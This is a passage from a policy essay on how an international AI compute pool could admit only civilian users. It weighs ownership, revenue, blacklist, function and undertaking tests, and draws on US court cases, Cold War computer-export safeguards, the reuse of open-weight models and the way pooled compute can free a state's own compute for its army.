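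The power to compel a company is therefore weak evidence of whether it is civilian now, but it does make the company's promises about future use less reliable. Under Discoverer's rules, for example, users agree not to apply their results to military purposes. A Chinese company could sign that promise sincerely and later be forced to break it. The risk would be greatest for a valuable model that the company kept secret, and small for a published one, which the army could download without compelling anybody. A pool could respond by letting companies run their most capable models at the facility but not take copies home. Many other governments can also requisition private property in an emergency, so it would be hard to justify applying this condition only to Chinese companies.

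The evidence on actual transfers is another reason to look at cases individually. In a commentary on its own report, CNAS (2021) says that Chinese companies have on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the army. It also says that the Trump administration called TikTok an active participant in fusion but could produce little evidence that the app had harmed national security.

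The Chinese government has accused its American critics of hypocrisy. Chinese scholars also use the term military-civil fusion for the Pentagon's ties with American universities and technology companies, and many regard the United States as the country that has achieved it most fully. The comparison is a good objection to a rule that would exclude Chinese applicants for military ties that American applicants also have, but it does not rebut the specific allegation that China used its supercomputers for nuclear weapons work.

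Official Chinese statements also stress the civilian benefits. The 2017 guideline says the military industry should better serve the national economy, and the BeiDou satellites show that a fusion project can be useful to civilians. But the same guideline calls for the two sectors to share their resources, so a foreign government that paid for a Chinese laboratory's computing time could reasonably ask who else would use the results.

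## What test of a civilian user could be applied to every country alike?

A pool with rival members needs a test that gives the same result for the same facts, whatever the applicant's country. Its staff could look at who owns the applicant, how much of its money comes from the armed forces, whether a government has listed it as a military company, what the applying unit does, or what the applicant will promise in writing. Governments already use versions of these tests, but often in laws that one country wrote to restrict another's companies.

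### Who owns the applicant?

Ownership is fairly easy to check, and the United States has a detailed rule to copy. The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends export restrictions on organisations named on certain US government lists to the foreign companies they own. It applies when listed organisations hold "50% or more, directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate", according to the law firm Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

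Under this rule, officials add stakes together, so two listed companies with 30% and 20% of a firm reach the threshold, as the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. The rule also applies down a chain of owners. If a listed arms maker owned half of a holding company that owned half of a software firm, the rule would cover the software firm, even though the arms maker's indirect share was only a quarter.

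The American rule doesn't count control without ownership, so an arms maker could hold 49% of a firm and choose most of its board without the rule automatically covering the firm. The rule also exempts US companies, even those that a listed party owns. A pool would have to drop that exemption and write its own definition of a military owner, because the American rule relies on American lists.

The Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The United States agreed to the suspension in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Other countries are unlikely to see a test as neutral if the country that wrote it suspends it in exchange for access to minerals.

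Refusing every state-owned applicant would let a pool avoid arguments about which owners are military, but it would also shut out railways, water companies and most public universities. It would affect countries with large public sectors much more than others.

### How much military money is too much?

A pool could instead refuse any user that gets more than, say, 10% of its revenue from armed forces. Neither the Affiliates Rule nor the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies uses such a revenue threshold, but the law behind the list includes a funding test.

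That law is Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021, which requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A company can qualify as one of several kinds of "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". According to the appeals judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, one kind is a company that knowingly accepts Chinese government help from a science or technology programme started by the country's military-industrial planners. The definition sets no minimum amount of help, so a small grant could be enough.

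A percentage limit would be less strict, but it measures how much a company depends on the armed forces, not how much it helps them. Suppose an air force pays $50 million for a trained model. A seller with $10 billion in revenue would pass easily, because the contract is 0.5% of its business, while a start-up with $60 million in revenue would fail at 83%, even though the air force gets the same model.

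Accountants would also have to decide what counts as military revenue. An AI developer that sells to a contractor supplying the army would record a civilian customer, and some contracts are secret. A revenue limit is therefore most reliable for the companies that least need checking, such as a listed company that publishes detailed accounts and sells directly to a defence ministry.

### What does a place on the Pentagon's list mean?

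The Section 1260H list began with 47 entities and grew to 188 in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026). It now includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's leading AI companies, as Avcıoğlu (2026) reports in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms*. Most Americans may still trade with listed companies, but since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not buy from them directly, and other departments may not give them certain grants and loans.

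Congress has made it much easier to put a company on the list. Since amendments in 2024, a "contributor" can be a company affiliated with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies, or one the Chinese government has named a "Single Champion", a title for leading manufacturers of a particular product. A company can meet either criterion without doing military work.

The list also misses some companies that do military work, because it covers only those operating directly or indirectly in the United States. In June the Pentagon removed ten entities that did not operate there, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List*. A pool that used the list could therefore admit a Chinese missile maker with no American business while refusing a Chinese maker of washing machines.

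Politics may affect when the list comes out and which companies are on it. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a similar update, which appeared to drop two large memory-chip makers, and withdrew it at once without explanation. Both companies were on the June list, which came out a few weeks after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The record doesn't show why the Pentagon changed course, but a pool that followed the list would have had to change its own decisions without knowing the reason.

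### What did the courts require as proof?

Several companies have sued to get off these lists, and the results have varied because the laws, the evidence and the lawyers' arguments differed.

Xiaomi, which makes phones, won its challenge to a Pentagon listing in 2021 under an older law, which covered companies "owned or controlled by, or affiliated with, the People's Liberation Army" or a Chinese ministry, and companies owned by defence-industry affiliates. The Pentagon claimed only that Xiaomi was affiliated with the state. The judge took "affiliated" to mean common ownership or control, which the Pentagon had not shown, according to Linklaters' *The Xiaomi States*. The Pentagon's whole written case was a two-page memorandum with errors, according to Thompson Hine's *Company designated as a Communist Chinese military company obtains court injunction* (2021). The judge blocked the investment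 ban that came with the listing, and two months later the Pentagon told the court it would drop Xiaomi from the list, as Law360's *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2021) records.

DJI, the world's largest drone maker, faced the broader wording of Section 1260H and has had only partial success. In August 2026 an appeals court asked whether the Pentagon had "substantial evidence", a low bar that requires only what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. The Pentagon had a news article saying that a Chinese planning agency with links to the military had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". The article said such centres get tax breaks and cash subsidies of up to 15 million yuan (about $2 million). DJI's lawyers said it had never received anything through the programme, but Garcia held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that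 it had.

DJI won on another point. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon also had to find that the company "contributes" to China's defence industry. The Pentagon's report had a section on this, but officials had blacked out every word except the heading. The trial judge had relied instead on arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. The appeals court said a judge may not supply an agency's reasons for it. It told the trial court to reconsider the point and said it could read the classified version.

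Four days later, the same appeals court ruled for Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, on a question of procedure. The court held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. The government had warned that companies might use the notice to hide their ties, for example by moving assets into new firms. The court found no specific reason to expect that of Hesai, which is publicly traded and was already on the list.

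DJI had also complained about the lack of notice, but it lost because its lawyers argued the point differently from Hesai's. To claim this protection, a company must show damage to its reputation plus something more. Hesai said the law now barred it from being considered for government contracts, which was plainly true. DJI could have pressed the same argument, but it said instead that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe of a market leader.

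Neither ruling took a company off the list. The court left Hesai's listing in place while the Pentagon corrects its procedure, and it did not decide whether Hesai has military ties. A week before the DJI decision, a trial judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company, after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Alibaba has also sued, according to CNA's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*.

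The cases show how a pool should make decisions, though they are a poor guide to which companies are military. A pool should give its own reasons, based on facts about the applicant, and let the applicant respond before it decides. The government reasonably fears that companies would rearrange their ownership, and a pool could address this by judging applicants on their ownership and contracts over the previous two years.

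### What does the unit do, and what will it promise?

Export-control officials also ask what a buyer does. The US rule on "military end users" covers armed services, national police and intelligence organisations, and anyone whose work is meant to support military uses. The EU's dual-use regulation depends more on what the goods are for. If a country is under an arms embargo, the regulation can require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items intended for a military end-use there, such as becoming part of a weapon or helping to make one.

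Neither rule treats all countries alike. The EU clause depends on an embargo, and the American controls apply to military end users in certain countries, including China, as Mondaq's *Department Of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* notes. A pool could still test a user's function without using a list of countries.

The pool could also assess only the unit that wants the computing time instead of the whole organisation, much as CERN admits civilian groups from institutes that do military research elsewhere. Staff would ask who will hold the accounts, who pays those people, what else they work on and who will receive the results. A university's medical school would then not be disqualified because the university also has a defence laboratory.

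That makes the test more precise but also more work, and a researcher can still copy a trained model to a colleague in the defence laboratory in minutes. The pool could prevent this by keeping the model on its own machines, but then the medical school couldn't install it in a hospital.

An undertaking is a written promise not to put the results to military use. Discoverer, the EuroHPC machine in Sofia, already requires one from its users, and ITER's members accept a similar duty for technology from the project. An undertaking costs almost nothing and gives the pool grounds to expel someone who breaks it, but it stops few applicants with military plans except those unwilling to lie.

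A promise is also weak evidence of what customers will do. DJI has policies against military use of its drones, yet modified DJI drones have appeared in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The trial judge called the policies "irrelevant" for that reason, according to *DJI loses lawsuit over classification as Chinese military company* (Ha, 2025). The appeals court has since overturned his finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but it did so because the Pentagon had not given an explanation, not because of the policies.

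### Five applicants

The tests disagree most about organisations that are partly military. The applicants below are invented, and each has a particular project in mind:

- A state-owned telecoms firm gets 5% of its revenue from the defence ministry. It wants to predict faults in its phone masts.
- A university has one defence laboratory, which brings in 4% of its income. Its medical school wants to train a model to read cancer scans.
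- A private AI developer has a military contract worth 1% of its revenue. It wants to train its next general-purpose model, which it will also supply to the army.
- An arms maker owns 49% of a software firm. The firm wants to develop missile guidance for that arms maker, its main customer.
- A start-up sells camera drones in shops, and the army buys 30% of them. The start-up wants to make the drones better at avoiding trees.

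Whether a test gets one of these wrong depends on the pool's policy. The table assumes a policy of keeping the pool's compute out of products made for an army or supplied to one under contract, while allowing its use for ordinary goods that soldiers might buy.

An applicant fails the ownership test if armed forces or arms makers own half or more of it, and fails the revenue test if it gets over 10% of its revenue directly from armed forces or defence ministries. The list applies criteria as broad as Section 1260H's to every country. The function test covers only the unit applying, and the undertaking prohibits military use of the results.

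| Applicant | Right answer | Ownership | Revenue | List | Function of unit | Undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms firm | Admit | Admits | Admits | Refuses (wrong) | Admits | Admits |
| University medical school | Admit | Admits | Admits | Refuses (wrong) | Admits | Admits |
| AI developer | Refuse | Admits (wrong) | Admits (wrong) | Refuses | Unclear | Refuses, if the developer is honest |
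| Firm 49% owned by an arms maker | Refuse | Admits (wrong) | Admits (wrong) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, if the firm is honest |
| Drone start-up | Admit | Admits | Refuses (wrong) | Probably refuses (wrong) | Admits | Depends on the wording |

The ownership test admits everyone here, including the missile project, because 49% is below the threshold. It can also wrongly exclude people, such as cancer researchers at an army-owned hospital.

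The revenue test gets three of the five wrong. It admits the software firm because it doesn't count sales to arms makers as military. The pool could fix that by counting them, but the test would still be wrong about the AI developer, whose contract is small compared with its other business, and the start-up, which only sold a popular drone.

The list would exclude all or nearly all applicants. The telecoms firm is state-owned and the university has a military laboratory, so both would fail, while the start-up's result would depend on an official's opinion of drones. Criteria this broad exclude the two projects that the pool should refuse, but they don't distinguish those projects from the others.

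The function test does best, partly because the table assumes the facts about each project are known. Real staff would have only an application form, some interviews and whatever they could learn from the jobs. Ownership and revenue are still useful for deciding whom to question more closely. A software firm that is 49% owned by an arms maker should get a much longer interview than a medical school.

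The start-up can sign the undertaking only if the wording is limited to its own military use of the results, because it can't promise that no soldier will ever fly the drone.

The function test gives no clear answer for the AI developer, because the unit that trains the model supplies the same model to millions of civilians and one army. The case arguably resembles that of the drone, since the army buys what everyone else buys. It differs in that the developer has a contract to supply the army and may adapt the model for it, so the developer knows that the army will use a model trained with the pool's compute. Several of the world's leading AI developers are in the same position.

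### How would American and European developers do?

In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2025 the French developer Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones. A strict reviewer would call these deals military ties, although they do not by themselves show that a company builds weapons.

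All five would probably pass the ownership test, since no army or arms maker is known to own half of any of them. Google would easily pass the revenue test. Even if the Pentagon paid the full $200 million in one year, that would be less than a tenth of 1% of the revenue of Google's parent company. A smaller developer could come closer to a 10% limit but would probably still pass.

Applying Section 1260H's criteria worldwide would exclude most of them, along with much of American science. A university with a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would closely fit the definition if "China" were replaced with "the United States", because it receives assistance through a science and technology effort that a military planning body started.

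The function test would again depend on the model. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to make their strongest models work on classified as well as unclassified networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Expands Classified AI Power as UN Races to Contain Global Risk*. If a company agrees, its general research unit is also supplying the military and could hardly sign an undertaking that the military would not use the results.

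Anthropic shows how quickly a company's position can change. At the time of IBTimes UK's article, Anthropic was the only AI company whose systems were available on classified networks, through third parties, and the government had to follow its usage policies. The Pentagon had pressed the company to remove safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and later declared it a risk to the US supply chain. In April 2026 an appeals court declined to suspend that label while it reviewed the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

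That label means more or less the opposite of a Section 1260H listing. The US government lists DJI for its alleged closeness to the Chinese military, whereas it labelled Anthropic a danger to the US military. A pool that refused every company on a government blacklist would treat the two the same way. The pool would also need to check military ties at least once a year, because an approval could be badly out of date by then.

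### Is a rule that bars them unworkable, or merely even-handed?

A rule barring every company with a military contract from the pool would exclude OpenAI and Google, and any of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent that had such a contract. American officials might call this absurd, since it would shut out many of the people who best know how to use the pooled compute.

Whether it is absurd to exclude nearly every large AI developer depends on what the pool is for. A pool for science could refuse them all and still fill its hours with protein models, climate simulations and medical research. But if governments built the pool to train the largest models, excluding nearly everyone able to do so would defeat its purpose.

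Companies would also try to get round the rule by moving their military contracts into a subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule would not catch this, because it extends restrictions from an owner to the companies it owns, but not from a subsidiary to its parent. The pool would have to count contracts held by the applicant's owners and by every company the applicant owns, which would be tedious but possible.

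A harder problem is that developers might not be free to give up military work. The Pentagon wants their best models and has put pressure on Anthropic for resisting its terms. A developer that dropped its defence contracts to qualify for an international pool might expect similar treatment. Chinese companies would find it at least as hard to refuse if the army wanted their help. The US and Chinese governments would then have reason to oppose the rule, which they would both have to sign.

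This is a serious objection to the rule, but it applies equally to both sides. If a government wants its own developers admitted despite their military contracts, but its rival's developers refused because of theirs, it is asking for an exemption and can't expect the rival to help pay for it.

DJI made a version of this complaint in court, arguing that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan held the same Chinese technology-centre status and also made products with military applications, yet the Pentagon had not listed them. Garcia answered that the facts about those companies were not in the record, and that an agency need not search worldwide for similar companies before listing one. That is reasonable for an American official with a limited budget. But a pool would only have to compare its own applicants, so it would have much less excuse for treating similar ones differently.

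Identical rules can have unequal effects. A ban on state-owned applicants would mostly affect China, while a ban on military contracts would most affect countries where contracts are public. Researchers at CSET identified many of the Chinese army's AI suppliers from its published notices, but outsiders cannot count the secret suppliers in China or any other country. The pool could require every applicant to declare its military contracts, including whether it has secret ones, and withdraw access from any that lied. Some companies would be legally barred from answering, and the pool would have to assume that they have military contracts.

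On balance, a bar on companies with military contracts treats countries alike and could work for a pool devoted to science, but it would probably fail in a pool meant for the leading developers. Members of that pool would have to judge each project and decide whether the finished model may go to an army, which raises the hard case in the table again.

### Could rivals keep a joint list?

China is unlikely to accept an American list. After the June update, its foreign ministry accused Washington of "formulating discriminatory lists to go after Chinese businesses". The United States would presumably object just as strongly to a Chinese list that included Google.

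Voting on a joint list would be difficult too. If every member had to agree to each name, China could protect Chinese companies and the United States American ones, and the list would soon consist of companies from countries with few allies among the members. If a majority could decide, an outvoted country might stop paying, and one that supplied the chips or the electricity would be especially tempted to.

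Rivals might find it easier to agree on a register of facts. Each member would declare its armed forces, intelligence services, arms makers and military laboratories, along with any organisation that had military contracts above a fixed size. The treaty would set the consequences of each fact in advance. An entry might record that a company had two contracts with its country's navy, worth $6 million in total, without having to call it a "military company". The Antarctic Treaty similarly requires its parties to give notice of military personnel and equipment.

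States would omit some entries, so other members would need a right to challenge an entry or an omission with evidence such as a procurement notice, a company filing or a research paper. An independent panel would show the organisation that evidence and hear its reply before deciding, as the Hesai court required of the Pentagon.

Secret evidence is the main obstacle to a common test. In an American court, the government may show classified material to the judge without showing it to the company in the case. A panel with American and Chinese members could not work that way, because neither government would show its intelligence to the other's citizens. The panel would have to ignore evidence it couldn't share with the applicant, so it would admit some military units.

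That may be an acceptable drawback. If one member could exclude another's university by claiming to have secret information, the second would soon make similar claims about the first's universities in retaliation. A government with a suspicion it can't explain could instead ask the pool's staff to watch a particular job more closely. The staff could do this for a few jobs without accusing anyone, but there wouldn't be enough of them to do it for hundreds.

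## Does a civilian-only rule deny armies anything?

Under a civilian-only rule, an army could still submit a military job disguised as civilian work. It may also benefit from the pool without opening an account. It can adapt models that civilian users publish, run its work on domestic computers freed up when civilian work moves to the pool, or take over a civilian project years later.

### What the operator can see

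A computing centre's staff can learn a lot about a job without opening any files. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulators, lists what staff can observe: how many chips a customer asked for, how long the chips ran, how much power they drew and how much data moved between servers. A job that keeps changing a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, is training the model and not just running it.

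Counters on the chips can also show how precise their calculations are. Physics simulations usually need more digits than AI training does, so the counters would probably reveal a laboratory that was simulating a warhead while claiming to train a chatbot.

Operators also already know how much computing a job uses, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and this can rule out some projects, since nobody trains one of the world's largest models in a thousand chip-hours. But the size of a job doesn't reliably show whether it is military or civilian. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, American security agencies reviewing export limits on computers in the late 1990s found military uses at many performance levels and "no definitive line" between them.

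Better verification tools may come. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would meter their own work and hold a secret key, which could make their reports hard to forge. It also describes methods that let customers prove particular facts about a job without revealing their code or data. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats even simpler checks as unsolved problems, such as telling whether a training job exceeds a size limit. Customers can add meaningless calculations to distort the measurements, or split a job between several accounts and computing centres.

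A pool could also require users to declare exactly how they produced a model, and then check their declarations, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes. This would catch a user who lied about the code or the data, but the declarations would expose a company's most valuable secrets. Even an accurate declaration would not show what the user will do with the model.

### The same model for traffic and for targeting

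A city's traffic planners might want a model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs, to count the lorries on each road. They would train it on labelled images, much as a defence ministry would train a drone-vision model to choose targets. The two projects could use the same code, the same number of chips and mostly the same photographs, and both models would produce a list of positions and labels.

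A reviewer is most likely to detect a military job from its data. Traffic planners have no use for photographs of tanks under camouflage nets, so a reviewer who found thousands of them in a traffic-planning job would have good reason to stop it.

An army can get around a civilian-only rule by dividing the work. It trains an ordinary vehicle-detection model at the pool, then trains it a little more on tank photographs at home. If the first stage took 10,000 chip-hours and the second took 100 (invented figures), the pool would have done about 99% of the computing without holding a single military photograph. Pool staff could read every file and find only what looked like a traffic model, and some of the people who built it might not know that it had a military purpose.

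*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, concludes from this kind of overlap that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is impossible. It contrasts AI with uranium. Reactors can run on low-enriched uranium, while bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can measure enrichment. The contrast fits the vehicle finder, but the conclusion is too strong. A service that wants to search intercepted messages has to load them, and a navy that wants to train a model on submarine recordings has to load those. A service can disguise the general part of a project, but this gets much harder as the data become more specific.

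Technical proposals for detecting military use follow the same pattern. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that chips could block training on particular kinds of risky biological data, which an inspector could define in advance. It also suggests that a chip might recognise that it is operating a military drone and lock itself, but calls this more speculative. A chip in a flying drone might at least receive signals from the drone's motors and cameras, whereas a data-centre chip training a model to find vehicles months earlier would receive only photographs.

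Inspectors may learn more from people than from chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that whistleblowers and interviews will be effective for checking a wide range of claims. An engineer could report that the traffic model is going to an air base, which inspectors couldn't tell from the job's power consumption. But an engineer in a country that imprisons whistleblowers will probably keep quiet, so this check would work best on the more open members.

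### Computers sold on condition of inspection

Long before AI, Western governments had to judge what computing would be used for when they sold powerful computers to the Soviet Union and India. They tried to limit the machines to civilian use with promises, visits and logs.

In 1970 the British firm International Computers Limited wanted to sell two large computers to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, south of Moscow. The United States objected. By that September its officials had worked out the conditions they would need, according to a CIA memo, *Material for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy Staff* (Allen, 1970). The following March the MP Tam Dalyell asked the prime minister, Edward Heath, whether President Nixon was demanding on-site inspections and limits on the computers' operations. Heath refused to give details (Hansard, 1971).

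In July Heath announced that the Americans had withdrawn their objection to the sale, worth over £5 million. He told Parliament, in a written answer recorded in Hansard, that the contract would be designed to ensure that the Soviets used the machines "solely for peaceful purposes", but he did not explain how. Without the terms it is hard to judge whether they worked. The institute was fairly easy to watch, because it had cooperated with CERN since 1967 and foreign physicists took part in experiments there. They might have noticed if the computers were always busy with other work.

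American rules from a few years later are much better documented. A White House directive, reproduced in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), set conditions for selling mid-sized computers to communist countries. The buyer had to sign a statement of peaceful use and give the seller's Western staff free access. The staff had to visit monthly, or quarterly for the smaller machines, and report what they found. Officials considered larger machines case by case.

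In one of those larger cases, IBM proposed to sell a system to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. It had two linked central computers and was meant to book hotels, trains and theatre seats for up to 11 million travellers a year. An American task force spent months looking for ways to stop the Soviets from using the system for anything else, and its report is attached to Ellsworth (1975), *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*.

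The task force first tried to make the computers useless for weapons work. Weapons calculations need floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers, but hotel bookings can be processed without it. IBM could have disabled floating-point arithmetic for about $50,000, but the Soviets could have restored it by reloading a small disk and slightly changing the wiring. The task force considered several other modifications and concluded that none was both affordable and hard to reverse.

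The supervision terms required IBM engineers to stay on site for at least three years, and until Intourist's own work took up 75% of the system's time. Every month Intourist would report each computer's hours under thirteen headings, and an IBM representative would countersign. If IBM's staff were absent for more than a quarter of a machine's running time, IBM had to say whether the machine had been idle or doing approved work. If the Soviets broke the terms, the United States could make IBM withdraw its staff and stop supplying spare parts.

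The task force thought these measures could be "reasonably effective" against significant military use. One of the two computers would often be on standby. An outside observer would have had very little chance of noticing secret work on it, but inspectors with the logs would have had some chance. The task force also warned that safeguards only make diversion less likely, so relying on them at many sites raises the chance that a serious case goes unnoticed somewhere. If each of twenty sites had a 5% chance of such a case, the chance of at least one would be about 64%. A pool has the advantage of being a single site, although it may run thousands of jobs.

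The task force found no safeguard against the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB had received a daily machine-made list of newly arrived tourists since 1961, and a better booking system would improve those lists. It didn't need to run a secret program, because the record of who was staying in which hotel was what it wanted. Similarly, the secret police wouldn't need to use a pool themselves if a civilian ministry trained a face-recognition model there for passport queues and let them search the results.

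India's purchase of an American supercomputer is the best evidence that inspection can stop something. India wanted the machine to forecast the monsoon, but American officials worried that it could also be used to design nuclear weapons and break codes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, by late 1986 the Americans had reportedly dropped their demands to operate the machine and make surprise inspections, because India considered both a breach of its sovereignty. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that the following October India settled for a single-processor Cray XMP-14, a weaker model than it had asked for, in a $20 million deal.

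The terms India finally accepted may have been tougher than those reports suggested. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, say the computer was under direct American security at the weather centre in New Delhi until 1994. Perhaps the Americans gave up running the machine but still controlled who could reach it.

Whatever the terms were, they kept some people out. In 1992 the Times of India complained that the weather centre had turned away engineers who brought "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Stuart Auerbach retold the story in a 1993 article, reprinted in *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021). He got it from Cray, which wanted to show that its safeguards worked, but a newspaper complaining about American high-handedness had no obvious reason to invent it. The engineers seem to have asked openly, though, so the refusal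 doesn't show that anyone would have caught a meteorologist who ran the same calculations and described them as wind modelling.

The Americans were less trusting about a second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Washington argued for two years about how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. By then Indian scientists had built their own computer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small processors. The latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and India could use it for nuclear work without anyone's permission.

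Cray's side called this a disaster for American business and for arms control. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research project against the spread of nuclear weapons, called it a vindication, because he thought making India build its own computer was better than selling it a good one. Both had a point, since the refusal delayed India but left it with a computer that no foreign guard watched.

There is little evidence on whether such rules catch cheats. The CIA file includes a review of the Commerce Department's compliance office, where three professionals read 2,324 intelligence reports in fiscal year 1975. More than half of the office's cases began with tips from people in the trade. The office had "no major and systematic means" of uncovering deliberate diversion, so a low number of known violations was not very reassuring. Most of the cases involved illegal shipments, which are easier to trace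 than misuse of a computer that stays in place.

An applicant's stated purpose can also be impossible to assess from outside. In 1996 American companies applied to export powerful computers to Russian nuclear-weapons laboratories, supposedly for modelling groundwater. The purpose was plausible, since weapons sites often have polluted groundwater. Washington refused because the computers might be diverted to military use, but Russia apparently obtained computers anyway, according to an American statement published by the Acronym Institute. An American spokesman said Russia might be allowed to keep them if it could show that the use was non-military. The groundwater modelling might well have been real and taken only a few hours a week, leaving the computers free for other work.

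The United States still requires security plans for some supercomputer exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, the buyer's security staff approve every user, inspect programs where necessary and keep usage logs for two years. American officials may inspect the site at short notice. These controls go well beyond a signed certificate of civilian use, such as the one provided by companies that pay to use Discoverer.

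However, the sample plan has a gap that matters for AI. It restricts "computational access", meaning the ability to create, load or run a program, but doesn't count someone who only sends data to an approved program and gets an answer back. That was sensible for bank transactions, but it also means that an officer who sent photographs to an approved vehicle finder and received a list of vehicles would not count as having access to the computer.

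### When anyone can download the result

An army does not need to disguise a project if civilians publish something close to what it wants. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. They built it from an early version of Llama, a language model that the American company Meta let the public download. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission, but it could not take back a model they had already downloaded.

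By October 2025 Reuters had reported Chinese military interest in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also publishes its weights. The models appeared in army procurement notices and research papers, and the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a self-driving military vehicle that used one. Notices and exhibits are evidence of what an army wants, but they don't establish how much of it works. Still, an army that had relied on an American model now had a domestic one to build on, so a foreign company's licence matters even less.

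Soviet bloc countries did something similar with IBM's software half a century earlier. They designed the Ryad family of computers to run programs written for IBM's System/360. This let them borrow software that had cost IBM and its customers several billion dollars, according to Goodman (1979) in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*. The programs and manuals were in thousands of offices around the world. Goodman thought there was no effective way to deny them to the bloc, and that a serious attempt would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union.

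But the bloc's engineers needed as long to produce their version as IBM had needed for the original, and it still wasn't as reliable. An AI model is easier to reuse because it will run on ordinary chips and a team can adapt it with modest extra training.

A CERN-like duty to publish would therefore undermine a civilian-only rule if it covered trained models. But if users may keep their models private, members lose their best way to check what the pool has produced.

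Members could require users to publish their methods and test results but keep the weights on the pool's machines, where outsiders could send questions under a named account. A hospital could then use a medical model without holding a copy. An army could also send questions through a front company, but the operator could cut off its access by closing the account, whereas Meta could not withdraw a model that had already been downloaded. However, honest scientists would lose the freedom to take the model apart, retrain it and run it offline.

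Rival states might also accept publication. If everyone can download the vehicle finder, none of the members' armies gains exclusive access to it. The armies would still gain unequally, because one with good engineers and plenty of its own chips can adapt a model in weeks, while a poorer one may never manage it. Non-state armed groups can download the vehicle finder too. These effects are worrying for a protein model that could help someone design a toxin, but not very worrying for a storm-forecasting model.

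### Filling the space that civilian work leaves

The last two methods involve something that came from the pool. An army can also gain without using anything from the pool, because compute granted for unrelated civilian work can free a state's own compute for military work. This is called *fungibility*.

Suppose a state owns 100 units of compute and uses 60 for civilian work and 40 for its armed forces. It joins a pool and receives 30 more units, for civilian work only. It moves 30 units of cancer research and climate modelling from its own computing centres to the pool and gives the freed machines to its armed forces. Civilian work still gets 60 units, but the armed forces now have 70, an increase of 75%. The state has broken no rule, and an inspector at the pool would find only civilian work.

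The result is different if the 30 units go to work the state would not otherwise have done. Civilian work then rises from 60 units to 90, and the army still has 40. Most real cases would probably fall in between.

| Home civilian work that moves to the pool | Total civilian work | Military work | Military gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| 15 units | 75 | 55 | 15 (38%) |
| 30 units | 60 | 70 | 30 (75%) |

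By moving civilian work to the pool, a state can free compute at home for its army, up to its share of the pool or the amount of civilian work it does at home, whichever is smaller. With a share of 30 units, a state that already used 90 of its own 100 units for the military could move only 10 units of civilian work, increasing its military compute by 11%. A state that used only 10 for the military could raise that to 40, four times as much. The largest proportional gain would therefore go to the army of a state that had used most of its compute for civilian work.

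A government can move civilian work to the pool and give the freed computers at home to its army only if it controls those computers. Where private companies own them, the army would have to rent the freed machines, and the company might prefer another customer. Some civilian work can't move to the pool, for example because a health service may not be allowed to send patient records abroad. Without a cap, a state that wanted more military computing could also buy it, so the pool mainly saves the state money.

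The obvious countermeasure is to require each member to keep its home civilian work at or above its old level, in this case 60 units. The army would then be limited to 40 units as long as the home total stayed at 100. But to enforce this, members would have to know what each state does with all its own computers, which is much more than they would need to know to run the pool. Armies would resist that more strongly than any rule about the pool.

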